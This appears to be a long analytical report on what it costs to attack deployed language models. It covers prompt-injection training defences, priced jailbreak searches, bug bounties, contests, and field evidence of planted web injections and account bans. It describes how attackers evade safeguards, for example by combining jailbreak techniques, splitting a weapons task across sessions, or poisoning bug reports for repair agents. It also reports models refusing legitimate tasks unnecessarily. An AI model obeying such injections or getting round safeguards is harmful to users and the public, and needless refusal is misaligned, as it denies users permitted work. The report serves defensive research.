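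SecPO also changes what the model learns from each attack. The training compares a good answer, which does what the user asked, with a bad one that obeys the injection. Leaving out a scaling factor, the model's score is

log(*P*(good) / *P*(bad)) − log(*P*₀(good) / *P*₀(bad))

where *P* is a probability under the model in training and *P*₀ a probability under the original, undefended model. The lower the score, the harder training pushes the model towards the good answer. MetaSecAlign, the earlier defence, takes *P*₀ from the original model's response to the document with the injection in it. SecPO takes it from the response to the clean document.

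Suppose the original model favours the bad answer by 100 to 1 when the injection is present, and the good answer by 100 to 1 when it isn't. A half-trained model gives both answers equal probability when the injection is present. By MetaSecAlign's measure, this model is already a hundred times better than the original, so the training updates shrink. By SecPO's measure, it is still a hundred times too weak, so the updates stay large.

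Chen and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table shows the share of 1,024 test cases in which an automated search found a working injection within 800 tries. Training did not use this kind of search.

| Model | MetaSecAlign | Stronger attacks, old target | Stronger attacks, new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |

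Most of the improvement on Llama-8B came from training on stronger attacks, while on Qwen3.6-27B the new target contributed more. Qwen3.6-27B was trained on attacks saved during Llama-8B's training, so its training included no attacks designed for its own weaknesses.

SecPO's protection extended well beyond its training material, which was written questions and instructions without any software tools. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, which require the model to use tools, a search of up to 800 tries succeeded 8.8% of the time against SecPO's Qwen3.6-27B and 78.8% of the time against MetaSecAlign's. When instructions were hidden in images, a search of up to 1,600 tries never succeeded against SecPO but succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against MetaSecAlign. This is the best evidence so far that training on known attacks can stop other kinds of attacks.

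Some evidence also suggests that each round made the next attack harder to find. After about 30 steps of SecPO's training on Llama-8B, the attacker rarely found an effective injection, while it kept finding much better ones against the older target. A successful cycle of observing and patching should produce this result, but the experiment involved only one kind of attacker, which did not retrain.

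SecPO relies on the surrounding software to mark which text the model should distrust. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, and Chen and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may defeat it.

### What a sixfold rise in price is worth

Chen and colleagues also measured what the AgentDojo attacks cost, which few studies of defences do. The averages in the table cover only successful searches.

| Model under attack | Mean cost | Median cost | Mean tries | Median tries | Scenarios broken |
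|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | $0.88 | $0.43 | 26 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, MetaSecAlign | $5.92 | $2.56 | 109 | 53 | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | $34.90 | $13.20 | 227 | 96 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | $8.64 | $1.44 | 164 | 29 | 11.3% |

Moving from MetaSecAlign to SecPO raised the mean cost of a successful attack about sixfold, from $5.92 to $34.90, and the median about fivefold. By itself, this increase would deter only attackers who expect to make between $6 and $35 from a success. An attacker who makes $1,000 would still get back about 29 times the cost, down from about 170 times. If one injection works on 100 copies of the same assistant, the cost per victim falls to 35 cents.

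But these averages leave out failed searches, so they understate the change. Only seven of the 80 searches against SecPO succeeded. Those seven cost about 15 cents per try, and at that rate a failed search of 800 tries costs $123. Including the cost of the 73 failures, each success cost about $1,300. The same calculation for MetaSecAlign gives about $18.

An attacker who stopped every search after 96 tries would still have found four of the seven successful attacks, at a cost of about $300 per success. If each success earned $1,000, this attacker would take in more than three times what they spent, while one who always ran the full search would lose money. The sixfold figure is therefore a fair guide only for attackers who can tell in advance which scenarios will work.

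The attacker's cost also depends on the attacking model, which SecPO can't control. Chen and colleagues ran these searches with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker. They have since released a version that uses cheaper models and can search all 80 scenarios for less than $200, even if every attempt fails. If it worked as well against SecPO as the original version did, seven successes would cost less than $29 each. Cheaper attacking models could therefore undo most of what the training achieved without anyone finding a new technique.

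GPT-5.5 resisted almost as many searches as SecPO did, but half of the successful searches against it cost no more than $1.44. Relying on the success rate alone is therefore risky, because a model that is hard to break in most situations can still be very cheap to break in a few.

### When a fix generalises

Training seems to generalise best when the attacker gains nothing by repeating a technique. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never changed, so one good technique kept earning rewards. PIPETTE removed most of the reward for familiar techniques. SecPO had a similar effect by updating the model after each batch of attacks, so techniques the model had learned to resist stopped working. This may be why SecPO did so well with only one attack method in its training. A developer could probably get much of the same benefit by attacking its newest model in every round, rather than collecting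 more attacks on an old one.

The training target matters because a model can resist attacks by becoming less useful. The table shows the share of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the models in He et al. completed when they were not under attack.

| Model | Before retraining | Imitation, RL-Hammer's attacks | Imitation, PISmith's attacks | Imitation, PIPETTE's attacks | Full PIPETTE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
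| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 49% | 54% | 59% | 65% |
| Llama-8B | 40% | 15% | 16% | 30% | 41% |

After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B was hijacked on only six of 40 tasks, but it could also complete less than half as many ordinary tasks as before, so some of its resistance may have come from doing less.

The full PIPETTE method avoids this loss by giving the model more precise feedback. The model learns to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. Training also rewards individual words that would be more likely if someone had told the model to ignore the injection, and penalises those that would be more likely if someone had told it to obey, so the model can learn which part of its response went wrong. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the full method cut the stronger search's success rate from 70% to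 5%, while ordinary performance fell only from 94% to 93%. However, the attacker in that test was a small model, and a stronger one might do considerably better.

Refusing is a particularly poor defence against prompt injection, because the user's request is legitimate. PromptGuard, a filter, discards any document it flags as suspicious, including the parts the user needs, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work can succeed by triggering it. In one of He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard let only 0.2% of attacks succeed, but the assistant completed 16% of its users' tasks, half as many as with no defence.

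Some leading models may have a milder form of this problem. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.5 both resisted every injection in a fixed set of attacks, but Opus completed only 70% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDyn, while GPT-5.5 completed 83%. They attribute much of the gap to unnecessary refusals. Qwen3.6-27B completed 72% both before and after SecPO training, although a test with only 60 tasks could easily miss a modest loss.

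When attacks are rare, even a small rise in false positives can turn away many customers for each attack. Suppose one message in 10,000 to the bookshop's assistant is an attack, and a patch makes the guard block one more innocent message in every 1,000. The shop then turns away about ten more customers for every attack it receives. After ten such patches, it would turn away about 100 more per attack. The developer can adjust the guard after each patch to keep its refusal rate steady, as Peng and colleagues did, but the guard will then miss some attacks it could have stopped.

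Better training may also make the remaining attacks harder to notice. Chen and colleagues examined 140 attacks that still worked against SecPO on a large set of simulated tasks. In 75 of them, the assistant completed both the user's task and the attacker's. A user in those cases would have had little reason to report a problem, and the developer would have had no example to train on.

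## What it costs to break a deployed model: priced tests, bounties and contests

Few of the laboratory experiments measured what an attack costs, and many left out the filters and monitors that developers put around their models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an American AI research non-profit, measured the cost of breaking complete systems through the same interfaces that developers sell to customers.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues started with 67 known jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Combining them gives more than a hundred million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

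They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it unless it worked on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

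| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers that people identified in a sample. However, the graders didn't check whether dangerous instructions were accurate, so the prices are for detailed answers that may be wrong.

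### How to put a price on a jailbreak

The averages in the table are simply what the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. That includes the cost of failed attempts, which the SecPO averages left out. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten successes may be ten minor variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would expect to spend before finding the first one:

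price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

They raise the number of candidates tried when the successful attacks share most of their techniques. The estimate assumes that an attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, then runs the promising ones on about a hundred to check that they are reliable. On that basis, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyberattacks, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs from $307 to $581. The exception is biology, where no attack was universal for either model.

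FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every field. The $58 is the average cost of developing a jailbreak that works in at least one field, and none worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in biology.

The estimates also depend on how efficiently the attacker searches. Without the quick test on eight requests, the figure for Gemini in chemistry rises from $307 to about $3,300. The models' ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried. The dollar amounts also leave out the work of building FAR.AI's search tools and the accounts a real attacker might lose.

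### What "none found" leaves open

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all the combinations do. The next random attempt is therefore unlikely to work, but three in 1,000 of a hundred million combinations is 300,000. Claude Fable 5 could pass the test and still have thousands of universal jailbreaks in this collection alone.

Timm and colleagues convert this limit into a dollar cost. They estimate that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their search method should expect to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The estimate is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five fields, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It therefore reflects the size of the search and doesn't show which of these defences is strongest.

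The $14,200 figure may also be too high. It is the same whether an attacker runs the quick test first or tests every candidate in full, although the quick test cut the estimates for Gemini by more than 80%. An efficient attacker's real minimum could therefore be well below it. The figure is also an expected cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

The more important gap is that the researchers excluded attacks that adapt to the target. Each attack was fixed in advance, apart from scripted follow-up messages. They say that adaptive searches can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but that running them on this scale would have cost too much. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search, which automatically found universal jailbreaks against the filters Anthropic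 uses on dangerous topics. The search triggers many warnings before it succeeds, so a developer that watches for accounts with a long run of blocked messages has a good chance of stopping it.

Other testers have broken models that passed FAR.AI's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

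OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Those figures probably measure the models' refusals without their surrounding filters, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's result. They suggest that the filters accounted for much of Sol's perfect score.

Still, the same 500 expert-chosen attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. Someone who can only combine techniques from the internet will have a much harder time with Claude.

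### Repairs that stop at the edge of a field

In a rare before-and-after comparison, FAR.AI also ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. In biology, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert-chosen attacks fell from ten to zero. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall.

All ten attacks stopped working, so whatever SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, changed covered more than a single wording. But the improvement didn't carry over to chemistry or explosives, even though an attacker could use much the same techniques there. We would expect this if the company had added a filter that recognises dangerous biology. Such a filter is useful, but it protects only one subject and leaves the jailbreaking techniques usable on others. We don't know whether the company was responding to attacks it had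 observed, so the comparison is better evidence of how narrow a repair can be than of what led to it.

A repair can also block only the exact wording of a known attack. Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of published jailbreaks because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated texts. They say the underlying mechanism carries over to the new versions. They didn't measure how much better these worked, but the hundred million possible combinations of old techniques give attackers many ways around a patch for one specific text.

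Some developers haven't even made that fix. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI study, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated searches. But resistance can still decline from one model to the next. While preparing GPT-6.2, the company saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The tests let OpenAI notice the problem before release, but the company had to restore some of the resistance it had already achieved.

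### Hours of expert work

Skilled labor is often the most expensive part of a new attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system, and more than seven hours in the newer one. If the expert's time is worth $100 an hour, the labor cost rose from about $17 to more than $700.

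That fortyfold increase is probably the best evidence that developers can make attacks take more work. But part of the increase arose because the expert used a publicly known attack on the older system and had to invent one for the newer system. Anyone who obtains the new attack can now use it without spending seven hours. AISI also doesn't say that the same company made both systems, so the comparison may not show one developer's progress.

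AISI's other measurements vary almost as much between systems and subjects as between releases.

| Comparison | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Latest models from different developers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |
| One model, biological misuse and other harmful requests | About 5 hours | About 10 minutes |

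The last two rows come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies. He calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on which experts do the work and what they already know, and attackers also improve. His team had still broken every system it tested, and he expected attacks to become more sophisticated wherever determined people keep trying.

Developers can't count on smarter models being harder to attack. In data from a public contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more.

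Some of that effort goes into finding and fixing weaknesses. AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes, changes in enforcement and further training of the company's filters. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest defences they tested to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was until recently rather pessimistic about defending models against misuse but is now fairly optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst of it, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

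This supports the case for repeated rounds of attack and repair, but it supports learning from deployment less strongly, because many of the attacks came from invited experts who, unlike criminals, reported what they found.

### What bounties buy

A developer can pay outsiders to search for attacks. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to recognise forbidden material in users' questions and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

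That early version refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing to be practical. The next version cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary messages and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the improved filters to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

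| Way of counting | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prize money per hour of searching | About $15 |
| Hours of searching per person who finished | About 925 |
| Labour per person who finished, at $100 an hour | About $92,500 |

The last figure is much higher than the roughly $700 for AISI's expert, partly because most of the contestants failed and many were presumably amateurs. The successful contestants spent far less than 925 hours each. The higher figure is a better estimate of what an attack costs someone who has to hire people without knowing who will succeed, while the $700 figure is better for someone who already employs a very good attacker.

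OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A prize like this measures what the company would pay for a break, which may be far from what it costs to find one. If the prize is too low, the best attackers may not take part, and some who succeed may prefer to sell or keep what they found.

Running the defence has also become cheaper, so better protection doesn't always cost a defender more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a light check on every conversation and a heavier one only when something looks suspicious. It needs about one-fortieth of the computing of a version that runs the heavier check on everything, and it refuses one in 2,000 messages in real traffic. It also held up well in more than 1,700 hours of expert attacks.

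Responding to a single jailbreak can still disrupt legitimate use. After someone reported one for Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on the model for 18 days. Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate coding requests, according to the security company F5.

### What contests measure

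Contests produce many more attempts than a team of experts can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI's help. Participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, such as shopping and handling customers' data. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

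About one attempt in 30 succeeded. If each attempt had cost one cent in computing, a success would have cost about 30 cents. The prizes came to $171,800, or just under $3 per successful attack. Individual successes varied widely around these low averages, because contestants who found an attack that worked could use it repeatedly on other agents.

Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere organised LLMail-Inject, a contest in which each participant wrote emails meant to make somebody else's assistant send a message to the attacker. The assistant first had to retrieve the email from an inbox, a step that many tests leave out. The email then had to escape detection and make the assistant send the right contents to the right address. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues report 208,095 distinct attacks from 839 participants. Most attempts failed at one of these steps.

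The scoring therefore included part of the effort of delivery, but contestants could try again for free and learned how far each email had got, which a criminal emailing a stranger would rarely know.

Gray Swan now reuses attacks from its contests to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 contests and 8.5 million conversations. In November 2026 it put the chance that one attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Gemini. A computer program can easily make that many attempts, but they would be more discouraging for a person who loses an account every few attempts.

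### When reading costs more than writing

Attackers can also do damage by making the defender spend money. Many software projects let anyone report a bug, and some now use AI agents to write the repairs. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) produced 51 misleading bug reports, and 90% led a widely used repair agent to make the change the attacker wanted. Some changes introduced security flaws, while others only wasted time.

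| Step | Who pays | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the report with a language model | Attacker | About $0.0003 |
| Screening it with a filter | Defender | $0.001 to $0.003 |
| Having the agent work on a repair | Defender | About $0.87 |

Suppose an attacker spends 30 cents to send 1,000 malicious reports. Screening them costs the project $1 to $3. The best filter in the study blocked 47% of malicious reports, so 530 would get through, and working on those would cost about $460. The project would therefore spend roughly 1,500 times as much as the attacker. The filter is still well worth buying, since it saves about $410 for at most $3.

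Checks on the finished repair were effective in 58% of cases and often needed a person's attention. If the three rates are independent, about one report in five gets past the filter, produces the change the attacker wants and escapes the later checks. Five reports cost the attacker less than a fifth of a cent.

Compromising a software project takes more than a fifth of a cent, because the attacker also needs accounts, and the project has to release the faulty code before anyone can profit from exploiting it. But an attacker who only wants to waste the project's money doesn't need the code to be released or exploited. Przymus and colleagues suggest that projects could let their agents act only on reports from trusted contributors, so that an attacker would first have to build a reputation. As with email, this would make attacks more expensive by requiring something besides the text.

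### Why the price says more than the success rate

Success rates depend heavily on how the tester asks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under one reusable attack. Cisco (2026) found that success rates for the same model could differ by as much as 55 percentage points between single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. A developer can therefore report a very low rate even if the model is easy to break.

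A price is harder to misread in this way because an attacker who finds a better method pays less. It also reflects the number of attempts, the cost of each and the time spent preparing them.

But a price has to be compared with what the attacker gains. Suppose learning the ending of a novel is worth a dollar to one of the bookshop's customers. A universal jailbreak that costs $278 isn't worth buying for one reader, but if a forum with 1,000 members shares it, each pays 28 cents for something worth a dollar. Even a $14,200 jailbreak would cost them only $14.20 each. For someone planning a biological attack, $14,200 might not be much of an obstacle even without sharing. The earlier break-even rule therefore needs the jailbreak's total value to everyone who will use it, which none of these tests measures.

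The attacker can also choose a different model. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can give equally useful help with a cyberattack, the attacker need only pay what it costs to break Grok. Claude's stronger defence keeps Anthropic from being the source of that help, but it protects the victim only if the attacker needs something only Claude can do. The choice of model matters less in biology, where none of FAR.AI's July attacks was universal against any of the four newest models. But models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro are easy to break in biology too, so an attacker willing to accept a less capable assistant can still get one cheaply.

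AISI sees a more limited benefit in defending the most capable models. Other developers will eventually match these models' abilities at lower cost, but strong safeguards can delay cheap access to the most dangerous abilities, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a way to grade individual jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the grades would depend on the capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. A developer could then fix a cheap, reusable jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon before one that costs more to find but only makes a chatbot rude.

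## What is known of real attacks on deployed language models

Contests and priced tests measure what recruited attackers can do. It is harder to find out what attackers do in practice, because few report their results. Researchers have to work from the traces attackers leave: jailbreaks they post on forums, instructions they plant in web pages, prompts that security products flag, and accounts that providers ban.

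### Jailbreaks that people share

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They tried the most popular kinds on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The table shows the share of forbidden questions that the model answered.

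| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| November 2023, after light rewording | Up to 38.8% | Up to 85.7% |

The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, although OpenAI could have read many of them online. One of the most effective stayed online for more than 240 days.

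By November most of the jailbreaks had stopped working, but OpenAI seems to have blocked their wording rather than the harmful requests. When the researchers attached a simple sum to a blocked jailbreak, the model refused to do the sum. Without any jailbreak, the November version answered 41.6% of the questions, many of which concerned fairly mild topics such as legal advice, so adding a well-known jailbreak made an answer less likely. Rewording a jailbreak usually improved its success rate within ten tries, and ten tries would cost a few cents at most.

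Copying a jailbreak from a forum has probably become much less reliable since then. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 attacks from online communities on nine commercial models, and about 1% to 3% of attempts succeeded, depending on where the attack came from. It used different questions from Shen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures don't give a rate of decline. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) likewise describes individual jailbreaks losing their effect as developers update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness remains.

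In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak filter goes out of date. They trained one on a month of jailbreaks and ordinary messages from early 2023, then tested it on messages from the rest of the year. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Retraining the filter every week on its own labels, with no further human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a setting that blocked one ordinary message in 1,000.

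This is good evidence that a developer can keep up with jailbreaks that change slowly. But Piet and colleagues assume that attackers neither know about the filter nor try to evade it. They also built a second detector, which tests a suspected jailbreak by combining it with known harmful questions. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained filter, but caught some new kinds that the filter had missed.

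Most people who jailbreak chatbots don't seem to be in an arms race with developers. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations and did not become more complex over time. The paper suggests that safety measures are improving enough to counter these attempts. Attempts may also stay simple because many of these users aren't trying very hard. In a survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), people said they jailbreak to explore a chatbot's limits, entertain themselves or get information it refuses to give.

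### Instructions planted in web pages

Prompt injections on public websites are easier to count. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases, then checked the matches. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates.

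Few of these were attempts at theft. In the archive, website operators had placed about 80% of them on their own sites. Some operators wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to catch automated visitors, and others wanted AI systems to recommend them. The most common template was a request for random numbers.

The researchers gave 100 of the injections to 13 models asked to summarise the pages. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed models such as GPT. Many of the smaller models failed because the pages were too long for them, so a low rate doesn't always mean a model resisted the injections.

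About two-thirds of the pages that had been archived a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. Many of these website operators had apparently left their injections in place, unlike spammers, who reword their messages when filters block them. The operators may not know or care whether the injections work.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It mostly found pranks, attempts at promotion and instructions meant to help or deter AI systems. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the page counts, so the absolute increase may be small.

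Both searches looked for familiar phrases on public pages, so they could not cover private emails or documents and would miss attacks that used unfamiliar wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

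### Detections and bans

Security companies can see attacks in private traffic, but only among their own customers. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts observed in May. Detections of short ones stayed roughly the same. Long prompts often include documents or web pages, so Check Point thinks the rise reflects more prompt injection.

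That is plausible, but three months is a short record, and Check Point sells protection against these attacks. Its customers were also giving AI systems more documents to read, which may have changed the kinds of long prompts its detector scanned. A detection doesn't mean the attack would have worked.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a clearer criminal attempt in *Fooling AI Agents*. In December 2025 it reported a scam page with hidden text instructing AI advertising reviewers to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working review system, and it acknowledged that most real injections had been much less serious than those researchers had demonstrated.

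AI developers have a better view of jailbreaks because they can examine the conversations. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of its bans, and nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed, so a rise in bans could reflect either more misuse or better monitoring.

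Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that a developer can catch an attacker and still miss much of the attack. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, though the test apparently failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

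### Fixes and returning flaws

Researchers rather than criminals discovered some of the best-documented attacks. In June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI that a malicious email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak private information from a user's inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw, known as ShadowLeak, by early August, about seven weeks after the report. In late September, Radware reported a variant called ZombieAgent that got around the fix, and OpenAI blocked it nearly twelve weeks later, in mid-December.

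OpenAI learned from each report, but its first fix did not cover a fairly close variant. If a criminal had found the variant instead and used it quietly, OpenAI might not have known it needed a second fix.

Check Point Research found two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Opening a project that contained a malicious settings file could run an attacker's command or expose a developer's access keys. Anthropic patched both flaws, but this did not protect users of several other programming assistants that also trust files in the projects they open. Months later, a self-spreading program planted itself in Claude Code and similar tools. These flaws were partly in ordinary software, so developers could fix them by changing which files an assistant trusts.

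Attackers can also use AI to adapt faster. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rebuild it until it escaped detection. The group was attacking ordinary computers, but the same method could work against any filter that an attacker can test repeatedly. A patch to such a filter would then stay effective for less time.

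### Why recorded losses are smaller than the tests suggest

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but few thefts by prompt injection have been confirmed in the field. By contrast, losses have been substantial in cases where criminals misused models, though it is difficult to know how much of the harm would have happened without AI. In one case that Anthropic describes, data thieves used Claude to reach airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

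Injection success rates differ partly because of effort. A laboratory attacker may make hundreds of attempts against a particular assistant, while most of the injected instructions on the web are old templates that nobody has adapted. Effort doesn't explain why more criminals haven't copied the laboratory attackers. There are four plausible reasons, which could all be true.

**Profiting may be hard.** In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley considered the same puzzle for ordinary internet crime, where most users escape harm each year even though many have poor security. They argue that an attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than it earned.

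Researchers could test this explanation by infiltrating a prompt injection campaign, as Kanich and colleagues did with the Storm botnet, and counting the hijacked assistants and the payments. If the main obstacle is making money from the attacks, they will find many hijacked assistants but few payments.

**Criminals may have easier routes than attacking language models.** Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods because tricking people still works very well. Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes this as its own speculation. Researchers could test it by comparing companies that make their staff harder to fool, for example by having them phone suppliers before changing bank details, with similar companies that don't. If criminals are choosing the easiest route, the first group should see more attacks on its AI assistants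 after making the change.

**AI agents may have had too little of value to attract attackers.** According to Google, even compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably in the past. Agents now have more tools, and security researcher Ariel Fogel warns that a prompt injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A company could test whether value matters by running decoy assistants that are identical except that some appear able to make payments. If it does, attackers who know about the difference should concentrate on the decoys that appear able to pay.

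**Successful attacks may go unseen.** Companies can test their monitoring by planting attacks, and they can also search old records with newer detectors. If they find many successful attacks that nobody noticed at the time, then recorded losses are low partly because monitoring missed them.

To see how the first and third reasons can combine, suppose a criminal pays $150 for a month's use of an injection tool and sends 100,000 emails. The 0.6% in the table is the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured for closed models. The other figures are invented, and the example ignores the cost of sending the emails.

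| | Few capable assistants | Many capable assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that an assistant reads | 10% | 50% |
| Assistants that obey | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Obedient assistants with access to something valuable | 5% | 25% |
| Of those, cases the criminal turns into money | 10% | 10% |
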